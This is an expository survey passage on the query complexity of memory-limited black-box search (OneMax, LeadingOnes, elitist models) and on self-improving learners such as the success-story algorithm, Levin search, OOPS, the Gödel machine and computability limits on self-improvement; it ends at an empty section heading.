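Let $S$ be a finite set of candidates and $\mathcal{F}$ a family of scoring functions on $S$, with higher scores better. For an algorithm $A$ and a function $f$, let $T(A,f)$ be the number of queries up to and including the first one that hits a best candidate. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, defines the black-box complexity of the family, for a class $\mathcal{A}$ of algorithms, as

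$$\inf_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \; \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; E[T(A,f)].$$

We score each algorithm by its average number of queries on the problem in the family where it does worst. The family's complexity is the best algorithm's score. We define complexity for a family because any single problem would have complexity 1, since some algorithm happens to propose the right answer first.

Restricting the class of algorithms can raise this number but never lower it, and any increase shows how much the restriction slows the search. To measure how much forgetting slows it, we compare algorithms that keep every earlier candidate and its score with algorithms that don't.

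Droste, Jansen and Wegener proposed the standard model of forgetting. Their memory-restricted algorithm has a fixed number of slots, each holding one earlier candidate and its score. The odds of the next proposal depend only on the contents of the slots, not on how many queries the algorithm has made. After each query, the algorithm chooses which candidate to drop. With one slot, this is a memoryless model whose state is a single candidate and its score. Wang's update rule is stricter, because it keeps the new candidate only if that candidate is better.

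Most of the results give only the order of growth. "Order $n \log n$" means that the number of queries is $n \log n$ up to a constant factor. Logarithms are to base 2.

### When a failure teaches nothing else

In the Needle problem, one candidate scores 1 and all the others score 0. An example is a lock with 10,000 combinations that gives no hint of how close a wrong combination is. A searcher with no memory draws a random combination each time and needs 10,000 tries on average. A searcher with a full record never repeats a combination, so the right one is equally likely to come up on any try from the first to the 10,000th, and the average is 5,000.5.

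In general, a full record of past guesses reduces the expected number of guesses from $|S|$ to $(|S|+1)/2$, and no algorithm can do better. Suppose the target is chosen uniformly at random. Any fixed list of distinct guesses is then equally likely to reach it at any position, so it takes $(|S|+1)/2$ guesses on average. A randomised algorithm picks one of these lists at random, so it has the same average. Yao's minimax principle, the main tool for proving lower bounds in this field, extends the bound from a random target to the worst target.

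One slot is enough to get the whole saving. The searcher can start at a random combination and add one each time, going from 9999 back to 0000. It only needs to remember its latest guess to avoid repeats, and the average is again 5,000.5. But this requires it to replace one failed guess with another that is no better. Wang's rule doesn't allow that, so the slot keeps the first failed guess, and the average rises back to almost 10,000.

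### OneMax

The OneMax problem gives partial credit, with a candidate scoring one point for each position where it agrees with a hidden string of $n$ bits. If the hidden string is 10110, the candidate 11100 agrees in the first, third and fifth positions and scores 3. This is the board game Mastermind with two colours, if the only feedback is the number of pegs with the right colour in the right position.

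A simple hill-climber flips one random bit and keeps the result if the score rises. With $k$ wrong bits left, it picks one of them with probability $k/n$, so the next improvement takes $n/k$ queries on average. The expected total is of order $n \log n$, or about 6,800 queries for $n = 1{,}000$ and a random start. The last wrong bit takes 1,000 of these on average, because the climber keeps retesting bits that are already right. A searcher that records which bits it has tested needs at most 1,001 queries.

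The best algorithms need far fewer queries. The hidden string contains $n$ bits of information, and each score is one of $n+1$ numbers, so it supplies at most $\log(n+1)$ bits. Any algorithm therefore needs at least about $n/\log n$ queries, or 100 for $n = 1{,}000$. Erdős and Rényi showed in 1963 that random guesses come within a constant factor of this limit.

A rough calculation shows why random guesses work. Suppose a wrong string differs from the hidden one in $d$ positions. A random guess matches the two strings equally well only if it agrees with the hidden string in exactly half of those positions, which happens with probability around $1/\sqrt{d}$. Most wrong strings differ in about $n/2$ positions, so each answer rules out all but a fraction of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of them. Ruling out all of the approximately $2^n$ wrong strings therefore takes roughly $2n/\log n$ guesses, or 200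 for $n = 1{,}000$.

These guesses are poor solutions, since each typically gets about half the bits right. The searcher can choose them all before seeing any answers, so they don't get better over time, and the searcher makes progress only by adding to the record.

### A notebook inside the candidate

The random-guessing method uses every earlier answer, but Doerr and Winzen (2011) proved in *Playing Mastermind With Constant-Size Memory* that one memory slot is enough for order $n/\log n$ queries. This disproved a conjecture by Droste, Jansen and Wegener that an algorithm with one slot would need order $n \log n$ queries, like the hill-climber.

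Their method is easiest to follow with two slots. The algorithm divides the hidden string into blocks of about $\sqrt{n}$ positions and solves one block at a time. One slot holds the guess, in which the algorithm fills the current block with random bits and leaves the rest unchanged. The other slot holds a string used as a notebook. After each guess, the algorithm copies the block's bits and the score, in binary, into unused positions of the notebook. The last bit of each string marks whether it is the notebook.

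Each block takes order $\sqrt{n}/\log n$ guesses, and each guess takes a little over $\sqrt{n}$ positions in the notebook. The notes for one block therefore take order $n/\log n$ positions, which fit in the notebook. Once the algorithm has enough notes, it solves the block, writes the solution into the guessing string, clears the notebook and starts on the next block. There are about $\sqrt{n}$ blocks, so the search takes order $n/\log n$ guesses in total.

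The notebook is itself a candidate, so writing each new note takes a query, which roughly doubles the total number of queries. With only one slot, the same string must hold both the guess and the notes. The algorithm alternates between queries that gather information and queries that only save the last score, and it leaves order $n/\log n$ positions free for notes until the end.

The algorithm keeps the notebook however badly it scores compared with the guessing string. A rule that always discards the worse candidate would destroy the notes.

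### Using failures within a round

Ordinary evolutionary algorithms mostly ignore bad candidates. Doerr points out that the fast OneMax algorithms learn as much from a bad candidate as from a good one, and describes a practical algorithm based on this observation, the $(1+(\lambda,\lambda))$ genetic algorithm.

Suppose a string of 10,000 bits has one wrong bit left. Flipping one random bit at a time takes 10,000 queries on average to fix it. The genetic algorithm instead makes, say, 100 copies and flips 100 random bits in each. A copy that misses the wrong bit scores 9,899, while one that happens to fix it scores 9,901. Both scores are well below the current 9,999, so the rule of keeping only improvements would reject every copy. But a copy with the correction scores two points higher than the others, so the algorithm can pick it out. It then mixes this best copy with the original string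 100 times, each time taking about one in a hundred of the changed bits.

With these settings, a round of 200 queries finds the answer about one time in five, so the search takes about 1,000 queries on average instead of 10,000. If the algorithm adjusts its settings suitably during the run, it solves OneMax in order $n$ queries. It needs to store its failures only until the end of the round, when it replaces the original with the result if the result is at least as good.

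### Problems that need two memories at once

For OneMax, one slot is as good as unlimited memory, apart from a constant factor. Storch constructed problems where one slot is almost useless. In the simplest version, the score of a particular candidate $h$ reveals where the best candidate is. An algorithm with one slot needs at most two queries, one for $h$ and one for the best candidate, while an algorithm with no slots can't store that score and has to guess.

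The second version splits the hint between two candidates, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The score of $h_1$ might be a random number, and the score of $h_2$ the sum of that number and the location of the best candidate. Neither score alone gives any information about the location. An algorithm with two slots reads both scores and finds the answer by its third query. An algorithm with one slot can also read both, but it must drop one before it makes its next proposal, so it needs at least $(|S|+1)/2$ queries, as it would without the hint. For 20-bit strings, that is more than 524,000 queries instead of three.

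Doerr and Winzen's notebook doesn't help here, because the algorithm can read a hint only by querying one exact string, which leaves no free positions for notes. In a real system, the two hints might be two error logs that someone must compare to locate a fault.

Storch built these problems to make the gap as large as possible, so they don't show how common such gaps are. But an algorithm doesn't always have to be designed around the hints to benefit from a second slot. For another of his problems, a standard genetic algorithm with two slots needs order $n^2$ queries, while every algorithm with one slot needs exponentially many.

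### Keeping only the best

So far the algorithm has been allowed to keep a bad candidate. In *Introducing Elitist Black-Box Models*, Doerr and Lengler (2015) studied elitist algorithms, which may store only the best candidates found so far. Nothing else the algorithm has tried may affect its later behaviour. It may break ties in any way, so a new candidate with an equal score can replace the old one. This makes the model slightly less restrictive than Wang's.

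A deterministic elitist algorithm with one memory slot can get stuck after a single failure. If its proposal is worse than the current candidate, it returns to its previous state and makes the same proposal again, forever. Random choice partly makes up for the lack of a record of failed proposals, because the algorithm will eventually try something else.

The elitist rule also prevents restarts. A fresh starting point is usually worse than the current candidate, so the algorithm has to discard it. Doerr and Lengler show that an algorithm may therefore find the answer quickly with high probability but still take exponentially long on average, because a few runs get trapped. An approach with an unknown success rate caused the same problem above, and the solution there was to abandon it and start again.

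On OneMax, the elitist rule slows the search less. With one slot, the algorithm learns only whether a new candidate is better, equal or worse. Each query therefore supplies at most $\log 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, so the algorithm needs at least order $n$ queries. Doerr and Lengler (2015), in *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions*, found an algorithm that achieves this order with a small, fixed chance of failure. For the average number of queries, Doerr's survey lists only a lower bound of order $n$ and an upper bound of order $n \log n$.

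Adding slots speeds up the search only slowly. With $\mu$ slots, a new candidate can rank between or level with the stored ones in $2\mu+1$ ways, so each query supplies about $\log \mu$ bits. Doerr and Lengler show that, for a wide range of $\mu$, the search takes on the order of $n/\log\mu$ queries, with a small chance of failure. Halving the number of queries therefore requires squaring the number of slots.

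### LeadingOnes

The clearest result on the keep-only-if-better rule concerns a problem called LeadingOnes, which has a hidden string and a hidden order of its positions. A candidate's score is the number of positions, taken in that order, that match the hidden string before the first mismatch.

Suppose the hidden string is again 10110 and the hidden order is 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. The candidate 11100 is right in positions 3, 1 and 5 and wrong in position 2, so it scores 3. Position 4 is also wrong, but correcting it first leaves the score at 3, whereas in OneMax it would raise the score to 4. Correcting position 2 raises the score to 4, and correcting position 4 after that raises it to 5. A program that runs in stages behaves like this if a fault in one stage stops the later stages from running.

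A hill-climber that flips one random bit has a $1/n$ chance of flipping the one that matters next. It needs about $n/2$ improvements, because the next position is already right half the time. That comes to about $n^2/2$ queries, or 500,000 for $n = 1{,}000$.

A searcher with a full record can use binary search. Once it has identified the positions that account for the current score, it flips half of the others. If the score rises, the next position it needs is in that half; otherwise it's in the other half. Each query halves the possibilities, so finding a position takes about $\log n$ queries, and finding the whole string takes at most about 10,000 when $n = 1{,}000$.

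Better methods search for several positions at once. Doerr and Winzen (2012) reduced the number of queries to order $n \log n/\log\log n$ in *Black-Box Complexity*. They also remark, without proof, that order $\sqrt{\log n}$ memory slots are enough for this, which is very few even for long strings. Afshani and colleagues later proved that the optimal number of queries with a full record is of order $n \log\log n$.

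*The (1+1) Elitist Black-Box Complexity of LeadingOnes* (Doerr and Lengler, 2016) proves that an algorithm that keeps only the best candidate needs order $n^2$ queries, so no such algorithm can beat the simple hill-climber by more than a constant factor. The bound holds even if the algorithm is given exact scores as well as comparisons.

### Why the notes don't fit

The result is surprising because a LeadingOnes candidate has plenty of room for notes. Positions after the first mistake don't affect the score, so the algorithm can write anything there. A copy with new notes gets the same score as the original, and the model allows ties.

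But the algorithm also has to remember which positions matter. Suppose $n = 1{,}000$ and the score is 900. Recording which of the $\binom{1000}{900}$ possible sets of 900 important positions is the right one takes about 464 bits, but only 100 positions are left for notes. By the same count, a complete record would fit only while the score is below about 230.

To turn this into a proof, Doerr and Lengler give the algorithm extra help. Each time it reaches a new score, they reveal all the important positions and let it rewrite the free ones. Then they hide the important positions again, but let it store every query until the score next rises. Even with this help, an algorithm near the end of the search needs order $n$ queries on average to pass a typical score level. There are order $n$ such levels, so the total is order $n^2$ queries.

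According to Doerr and Lengler, the lower bound would fail if the storage were larger by just a constant factor, because the algorithm could then use it efficiently for most of the search.

Even without notes, an elitist algorithm can learn from rejected candidates, because the program it is currently running can be evidence of past failures. Suppose a program proposes $c$ with probability 99% and $d$ with probability 1%, and no other program ever proposes $d$. If the system is now running $d$, then $c$ was probably tried and rejected, since otherwise the system would almost certainly have moved to $c$. If $c$ was equally likely at the outset to be better or worse than the program that proposed it, the chance that it was worse is now about 99%.

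The table gives the number of queries for the main problems, where $N$ is the number of candidates. The entries for OneMax and LeadingOnes are orders of growth.

| Problem | Full record | One slot, free choice of what to keep | One slot, only the best (ties allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | $(N+1)/2$ | $(N+1)/2$ | $(N+1)/2$ |
| OneMax | $n/\log n$ | $n/\log n$ | between $n$ and $n \log n$ |
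| Two hints | at most 3 | at least $(N+1)/2$ | at least $(N+1)/2$ |
| LeadingOnes | $n \log\log n$ | between $n \log\log n$ and $n^2$ | $n^2$ |

We can't tell from the LeadingOnes row how much of the loss comes from having one slot and how much from having to keep the best candidate. Separating the two would require the exact figure for one slot with a free choice of which candidate to keep.

### A full record and blind changes

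Memory doesn't help much if the improver can't use it to choose what to change. Lehre and Witt studied algorithms that keep every earlier candidate but make new ones only by picking an earlier candidate and flipping some number of randomly chosen bits. The algorithm may use the whole record to decide which candidate to pick and how many bits to flip, but not which bits. These algorithms need order $n \log n$ queries for OneMax and order $n^2$ for LeadingOnes, the same order as the hill-climbers that remember only their current string need.

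The algorithm needs far fewer evaluations if it can combine two earlier candidates. It can then keep a pair of strings that agree in exactly the positions it has already settled, and flip bits only where the two differ. Doerr reports that this method takes order $n$ evaluations for OneMax and at most order $n \log n$ for LeadingOnes.

So if a self-improving system keeps an archive of earlier versions but only makes blind random changes to one of them, these two problems give no reason to expect a large gain. The archive has to influence what the system changes, as well as which version it starts from.

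### Notes in a program's own text

Doerr and Winzen's algorithm keeps notes inside itself, and a self-modifying program can do the same by writing comments in its source code. To record a failure, the program must still have the test result when it writes the note, and the acceptance rule must let the annotated copy replace the original. Droste, Jansen and Wegener's model allows both, but Wang's allows neither.

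Letting an annotated copy with an equal score replace the original would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the program first adds the comment "next: try $c$" and then tests $c$. If $c$ fails, the comment still reads "next: try $c$", so the program has no record of whether it has run the test. It could choose at random in each generation, proposing $c$ with probability 90% and a copy marked "$c$ failed" with probability 10%. A real failure would then take ten generations on average to be recorded, and one good candidate in ten would be marked as failed without being tested.

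A note can count as an improvement if the score measures future progress. In Wang's example, a copy of $p_3$ that never proposes $p_4$, and splits that probability equally among its other three proposals, has an expected wait of 13/6 generations instead of 8/3, so the rule accepts it. But Wang's score is precomputed, so a system using it can learn that avoiding $p_4$ helps without ever testing $p_4$. The note would not raise the program's score on a benchmark that measures only performance on its present task.

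The order $n^2$ bound for LeadingOnes doesn't carry over directly to programs, because it depends on the limited space in a string of $n$ bits, whereas source code can grow to hold more notes in comments. Each note still requires an evaluation if it has to pass through the acceptance rule, and evaluating a program may take a lot of compute. Keeping the notes in a separate file avoids these extra evaluations, since the system can update the file after every test whether or not it accepts the candidate. The program and the file together form the augmented state.

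### Queries, computation and a fixed searcher

These theorems count queries and ignore the computation between them. In the maximum clique problem, we have $n$ people and want the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. An algorithm can learn who knows whom with one query for each pair, then work out the answer and submit it with one more query. For 100 people, it needs at most 4,951 queries. But the problem is NP-hard, so no known method always solves it in a reasonable time as $n$ grows, and the computation might take exponentially long.

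Working out what a record implies can be just as hard. Doerr and Winzen cite a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether any secret code fits a given list of Mastermind guesses and answers. For two colours, Bshouty found a set of order $n/\log n$ guesses whose answers a computer can decode in polynomial time, so the OneMax result doesn't depend on unlimited computation. For a self-improving system, counting queries makes sense if each evaluation takes a long training run, but it could be misleading if evaluations are quick and working out the next proposal is slow.

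The best algorithms are also designed for a known family of problems. The binary search for LeadingOnes works because its designer knows how the score depends on the hidden order. A system that also had to discover the structure of its problem would need more queries, and we can't tell from the theorems how many more.

Finally, the searcher never improves. A OneMax algorithm with 900 correct bits is no better at searching than it was at the start, because its designer fixed its rules in advance. In recursive self-improvement, an accepted program may also make better proposals. Each query that a record saves early on would then produce both the better program and its better proposals sooner. The theorems don't account for the gain from better proposals.

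## Self-modifying algorithms that use their own history, and what is proved about them

In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber designed learners that change how they search and keep a record so they can undo changes that turn out badly. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) describes a system with no fixed learning algorithm. It draws each instruction at random from a table of probabilities. Some instructions do arithmetic or act on the outside world, and others change the table. A sequence of table-changing instructions is a simple learning method. The system draws these instructions from the same table, so one change can make later changes more or less likely. The table is therefore both the current program and the improver. Schmidhuber called this incremental self-improvement.

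He also dropped the usual assumption that a learner can repeat a trial under the same conditions. The system has a single life, and learning uses up part of it. A change that takes a long time to compute must bring in enough extra reward to make up for that time.

### The success-story algorithm

Most random changes to the table do harm, so the system saves the old probabilities before each change. It keeps them on a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. The rule for using this stack became the success-story algorithm, described in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997).

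The stack also holds marks, each recording a time and the total reward up to then. The saved values above a mark show what the system changed after that time. At each check, the algorithm compares the average reward per step since the newest mark with the average since the mark below it, or since the start if there is no mark below. If the newest average is higher, the algorithm keeps the changes and adds a mark for the current time. Otherwise it restores the values saved above the newest mark, deletes that mark and repeats the comparison from the next mark down.

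Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to time $t$, and let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_k$ be the marks that survive a check at time $t$. Then

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_k)}{t-t_k}.$$

Suppose a system changed itself at time 40, when its total reward was 10, and again at time 80, when the total was 32. It is now time 100 and the total is 40.

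| Measured from | Reward since then | Steps since then | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 40 | 100 | 0.4 |
| the change at time 40 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |
| the change at time 80 | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |

The last average is lower than the one above it, so the algorithm undoes the second change. It then compares 0.5 with 0.4 and keeps the first change. It would have kept the second change too if the total had been above 43.

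The average since time 40 combines the stretch from 40 to 80 with the stretch since 80. The average since 80 is therefore higher than the average since 40 exactly when reward came in faster after the second change, at time 80, than between 40 and 80. Here reward came in at 0.55 per step between 40 and 80 and 0.4 per step after that.

The algorithm checks only the top of the stack, but the whole chain still holds. If the newest stretch passes, it was faster than every average in the chain at the previous check, so adding it raises all of those averages. The past stretches they must exceed don't change.

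### Credit for later changes

Wang's rule tests a change once, before accepting it. The success-story algorithm accepts a change, then tests it repeatedly afterward, counting all the reward received since the change, including reward that came from later changes. It can therefore keep a change that did harm at first but made a better change possible.

For example, suppose a system earns 0.5 per step until time 40. It then makes a change that slows it to 0.1 per step but leads to another change at time 60, after which it earns 1 per step. By time 100 it has earned $20 + 2 + 40 = 62$. If the algorithm next checks at time 100, it compares an average of 0.7 per step since time 40 with 0.62 overall and keeps both changes. If it checks at time 60, it compares 0.1 with 0.37 and undoes the first change before the second can happen.

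The outcome depends on when the algorithm checks, and Schmidhuber and colleagues say there is no good general way to choose the time in advance. In the 1994 system, the check runs after every instruction except while a self-modification is in progress. The 1997 system has an instruction that postpones the next check until a certain number of rewards have arrived, so the system can learn how long to wait between checks.

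### Why the algorithm needs no Markov assumption

Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Its convergence proof assumes a Markov environment and unlimited experience. The chain of inequalities needs neither assumption, because it describes rewards the system has already received and holds for any sequence of them.

For the same reason, the chain doesn't prove that a change caused the speed-up that followed it. Each change has only one history, so the algorithm judges it on a single example. If the tasks get easier, a useless change can survive, and if they get harder, the algorithm may undo a useful one. This is Heckman's problem of hidden differences, with changes in the environment in place of differences between people. To separate the two causes, the system would have to run with and without the change under the same conditions, but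 in this setting it can't reset the environment.

The algorithm also has to assume that changes that have survived so far will stay useful until the next check. Schmidhuber and colleagues don't claim that reward per fixed interval keeps rising, that the system finds the best policy, or that it improves at any particular speed. A system that never changes itself, or whose changes have all failed, satisfies the chain trivially.

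The stack keeps no record of failures either. When the algorithm undoes a change, it deletes the mark and the saved values, and nothing stops the system from making the same change again. The system's working memory isn't restored along with the table, so a note about the failure could survive there if the system happened to write one.

In one experiment, the system had to learn five formulas of increasing difficulty, from $x+y$ to $(x+y-z)^8$. It earned a reward only when its answer was within 0.0001 of the right one. It could compute the hardest formula almost perfectly after about $10^8$ trials, whereas random search would need about $10^{17}$. By then it had changed its own table about 500,000 times, and only about 200 changes were still on the stack. Early on it learned to modify itself much more often, but it did so less near the end, when it had little left to learn. The comparison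 with random search doesn't isolate the effect of the stack, because the system also practised on the easier formulas.

### Levin search

A second line of work starts from a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose solutions are quick to check. We give every program $q$ a probability $P(q)$, with shorter programs usually more likely, and choose a time budget $T$. The search runs each program for up to $P(q)\,T$ steps. If none solves the problem, the search doubles $T$ and starts again.

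Suppose a program has probability 1/1,000 and solves the problem in 50 steps. It gets enough time once $T$ reaches 50,000, which first happens in the round with $T = 65{,}536$. The rounds up to and including that one take at most $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 65{,}536 = 131{,}071$ steps. In general, if a solver $p$ takes $t(p)$ steps, Levin search finds a solution in fewer than $4\,t(p)/P(p)$ steps, ignoring overhead.

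The factor $1/P(p)$ doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor. But a program of 20 instructions chosen from 10 equally likely ones has probability $10^{-20}$, which makes the factor $10^{20}$. Schaul and Schmidhuber write in *Towards Practical Universal Search* that this potentially huge constant has kept the method from much practical use.

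Levin search needs no memory of failed runs because it reruns them in each round. The budget doubles every round, so all the earlier rounds together take less computation than the last one, and forgetting failures increases the total computation by at most about a factor of two.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tried the method on a maze with 952 open squares, in which the agent could sense only whether the way ahead, to the left or to the right was clear. Many squares look identical to the agent, so it can't choose its next move from what it senses alone. Levin search took about 97 million steps to find a program that follows a shortest path of 127 steps. The program goes forward to the fifth opening on the left, turns left, and repeats this six times, with the agent's place in the program serving as its memory.

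Q-learning never solved the maze within a billion steps, even when its input included the last five instructions it had carried out. When its input included its exact position, it needed about 695,000 steps. However, the Q-learners had no loop instruction, and the solution depends on two loops.

### Adaptive Levin search

Plain Levin search does not use what it learned from earlier problems. Adaptive Levin search changes its instruction probabilities after each success. For every position in the successful program, it raises the probability of the instruction used there from $P$ to $P + \gamma(1-P)$ and multiplies the probabilities of the other instructions by $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a learning rate.

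Learning from past solutions speeds up Levin search if the next solution resembles the last, but can slow it greatly if it doesn't. With nine equally likely instructions and $\gamma = 0.2$, one update makes a four-instruction solution about 46 times as likely. A program that differs from it in all four positions becomes 0.41 times as likely, so the search takes about 2.4 times as long to find it. If the system solves the same problem ten times and updates after each solution, finding that program takes about 7,500 times as long as it did before the first update.

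Schmidhuber and colleagues tested this in a smaller maze with seven goals. The system spent ten rounds on the first four goals, then ten on the first five, and so on up to seven. One version reset its probabilities whenever it got a new goal, and the other carried them over. They also ran both versions with the success-story algorithm, which could undo updates. The table shows how many steps, in thousands, the system took to find all the goals in the first round of each stage.

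| Method | 4 goals | 5 goals | 6 goals | 7 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 |
| Adaptive, reset at each stage | 12.9 | 382 | 553 | 650 |
| Adaptive, carried over | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 |
| Adaptive with undoing, reset | 12.2 | 237 | 331 | 405 |
| Adaptive with undoing, carried over | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 |

Learning from earlier goals made the search slower at the first stage, where the solutions were easy to find anyway, and up to about 120 times faster at the last stage. Carrying probabilities over from the previous stage slowed the search with five goals and sped it up with six and seven.

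Across the whole experiment, carrying probabilities over saved steps only when the system could undo updates. Without undoing, the system took 1.82 million steps when it carried its probabilities over and 1.67 million when it reset them. With undoing, it took 873,000 and 1.05 million. When probabilities were carried over, 63 changes remained at the end with the success-story algorithm and 996 without it. These figures use the best learning rate for each method on this task, so they favour the adaptive methods over plain Levin search. They probably also understate the value of undoing, because many learning rates failed completely without it and none failed with it.

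### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Adaptive Levin search makes some programs more likely by making others less likely, and its learning rate is a guess. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (OOPS, 2004) removed the learning rate. OOPS stores every successful program in memory that no later program can overwrite. New programs can call a stored program, or copy it and edit the copy.

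For each new task, OOPS sets a time budget $T$ and divides it between two searches, both of them forms of Levin search:

- Half the time goes to programs that begin with the latest successful program and continue it. OOPS tests these only on the new task.
- The other half goes to fresh programs. If the aim is a single program that solves every task so far, OOPS has to test these on all the tasks.

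If neither search succeeds, OOPS doubles $T$ and repeats both. It doesn't need to retest continuations on old tasks, because it adds an instruction to a program only when the running program needs one to continue. The program finishes old tasks without needing more instructions, so the added ones never run.

Schmidhuber states the guarantee in terms of how much time each program deserves. A searcher is $n$-bias-optimal if, for any total time $T_{\max}$, it solves every problem that has a solution $p$ with

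$$t(p) \le \frac{P(p)\,T_{\max}}{n},$$

where $t(p)$ includes the time to create and test $p$. Rearranged, the search takes at most $n\,t(p)/P(p)$ steps. For OOPS, Schmidhuber says that $n$ is a small number "such as 8". We can get 8 by multiplying three factors of two: one for splitting the time between two searches, one because the budget can overshoot by almost double, and one for the earlier rounds.

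$P$ includes the effect of the stored programs, since a program that calls one of them can be much shorter. Schmidhuber concludes that no bias-optimal searcher with the same starting probabilities and stored programs would be substantially faster. But if every solution has a tiny probability, the search can still be enormous. The bound also doesn't guarantee that any stored program will be useful for the next task.

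### When reuse pays

Reuse helps when it lowers $t(p)/P(p)$. Suppose a language has 20 equally likely instructions and the shortest solution to a new task takes ten of them, so its probability is $20^{-10}$. If a stored program replaces six of those instructions and calling it takes three, the new program needs only seven, and its probability is $20^3 = 8{,}000$ times as high. If the call takes seven instructions, writing the six again is shorter. Running time also matters, so a stored program that runs 10,000 times more slowly than the code it replaces would cancel the gain.

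When reusing stored programs doesn't help, OOPS loses little. Storing a program doesn't lower the probability of any program that already worked, because it only gives a meaning to calls that previously failed. If the aim is only to solve each new task, spending half the time on continuations at most doubles the search time. Once OOPS has found the best program for all the tasks, it wastes at most half of its future time looking for a better one.

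As the library of stored programs grows, each program takes more bits to address. Picking out one among 1,000 takes about ten bits. Schmidhuber expected that much of what later programs learn would be how to find and adapt earlier ones.

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on 60 tasks in a row. The first 30 were to write $k$ ones followed by $k$ twos, for $k$ from 1 to 30. OOPS found a general program for them in about 0.3 days on a personal computer. The other 30 were versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. OOPS solved these within a few more days, including the 30-disk version, whose shortest solution has more than a billion moves. He noted that other learners of the time typically failed when solutions were longer than about 100 moves.

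The earlier solution helped because OOPS could use it at the start of a program to change the probabilities of the instructions that followed. Schmidhuber reports that this made the search about 1,000 times faster. He chose the training tasks and the starting instructions, so the result shows that reuse can speed up search when the sequence of tasks is favorable, but not how often such sequences occur.

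### The Gödel machine

The methods described so far judge a change by trying it. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, changes its own code only after it finds a proof that the change will raise its expected utility. It can also rewrite its proof searcher, on the same condition. Its state can include a full history, but the history affects its code only by helping it find a proof. Even after a thousand failed attempts with one approach, the machine would still need a proof that giving up the approach is better.

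Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that this caution can make a machine reject real improvements. They give a program score 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. To confirm that $q$ improves on $p$, the machine has to establish that $p$ never outputs 1. Watching $p$ run can't settle this if $p$ runs forever, and some true statements of this kind have no proof in the machine's logic.

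The machine misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer can go through every possible proof in turn and list all the improvements that a fixed proof system certifies, but no computer can list all the real ones. If the certified list lacked only finitely many real improvements, someone could add them and get a complete list, which is impossible.

No other automatic test avoids the problem. Suppose a test always gives an answer and is meant to accept exactly the improvements over a program $p$ with score 0. We can write a program $q$ that runs the test on its own code, then outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. Moser and colleagues point out that a memory doesn't help the test. Whatever the test has stored, it is still a fixed procedure at that moment, so it is wrong about some $q$.

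A time limit blocks this trick, because $q$ can't finish running the test before its own time is up. The test can then be exactly right about scores within the time limit while the system gets worse overall. Suppose the first program solves ten tasks, all too slowly to count. Each update makes one task fast enough but leaves the program unable to solve another at any speed. The keep-only-if-better rule accepts every update, because each one raises the measured score. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5.

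Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. To recover from it, the system also needs a copy of the first program, which a system that stores only its current program no longer has.

### One fixed program can simulate the whole agent

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that rewriting their own improvers doesn't let these systems solve tasks that no fixed program could, provided their resources are fixed.

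Lu puts everything that can change into the state: the solver, the memory, the stored data, the evaluator, the improver and the history. This is an augmented state with even more in it. A resource $A$ supplies fixed answers to questions, as a database does. The theorem assumes that a program with access to $A$ can compute the initial state $s_0(x)$ from the input $x$, and can also compute each next state,

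$$s_{t+1}(x) = T^A(s_t(x)).$$

If the agent eventually gives the right yes-or-no answer on every input, then a single fixed program with access to $A$ solves the same task. This program computes the first state, applies $T^A$ repeatedly, and reports the final answer. When the agent replaces its improver, the program treats the new one as data and runs it. The number of revisions can vary between inputs and needs no upper limit.

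The theorem doesn't take time or storage into account, so it puts no limit on how much faster memory can make an agent. In Lu's example, an agent stores the answers to more and more questions in a table and uses a slow general method for the rest. It can answer a growing range of questions quickly, but the slow method could have answered all of them from the start. The savings in the earlier calculations and search theorems are of the same kind.

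### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the agent's choice of solver to be computable from $A$. Requiring only that each solver be computable would be too weak. For any single yes-or-no question, either the program that always outputs "yes" or the one that always outputs "no" is correct, and the difficulty is choosing between them.

The agent must also commit to its answers. Suppose it has to say whether a given program ever stops. It can answer "no" at first and switch to "yes" if it sees the program stop. It changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is right for every program. But nobody can tell in general whether a "no" is final, and no program can solve this task if it must commit to its answers. An agent that can revise forever can therefore get more tasks right in the long run than one that has to commit.

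A language model with fixed weights, deterministic output and a time limit doesn't expand the set of solvable tasks, because another program could compute the same outputs. A program can't compute truly random numbers, so Lu counts them as an extra resource.

The most important assumption for real systems concerns outside feedback. Agents learn from experiments, documents and people, and their own code may not be able to compute the information these sources provide. Lu counts such feedback as a second resource $E$, and the theorem then applies to $A$ and $E$ together. Access to $E$ leaves the set of solvable tasks unchanged if a program could compute $E$'s answers from $A$. Otherwise, it can enlarge the set even if the agent doesn't improve, because the agent only has to pass each question to $E$.

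A finite record of old answers can't enlarge the set of solvable tasks after access ends, because a fixed program could contain the same record. But this only means that a suitable program exists, not that the agent can find it. Suppose a person privately chooses "yes" or "no" and the agent has to name the choice. The task counts as solvable because one of two trivial programs is right, but computation can't reveal which one. A single message from the person can, and the agent never has to ask or guess again unless it erases the message. So the record can affect which tasks an agent actually solves, even though it doesn't change which tasks are solvable in principle.

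### Asking a teacher fewer questions

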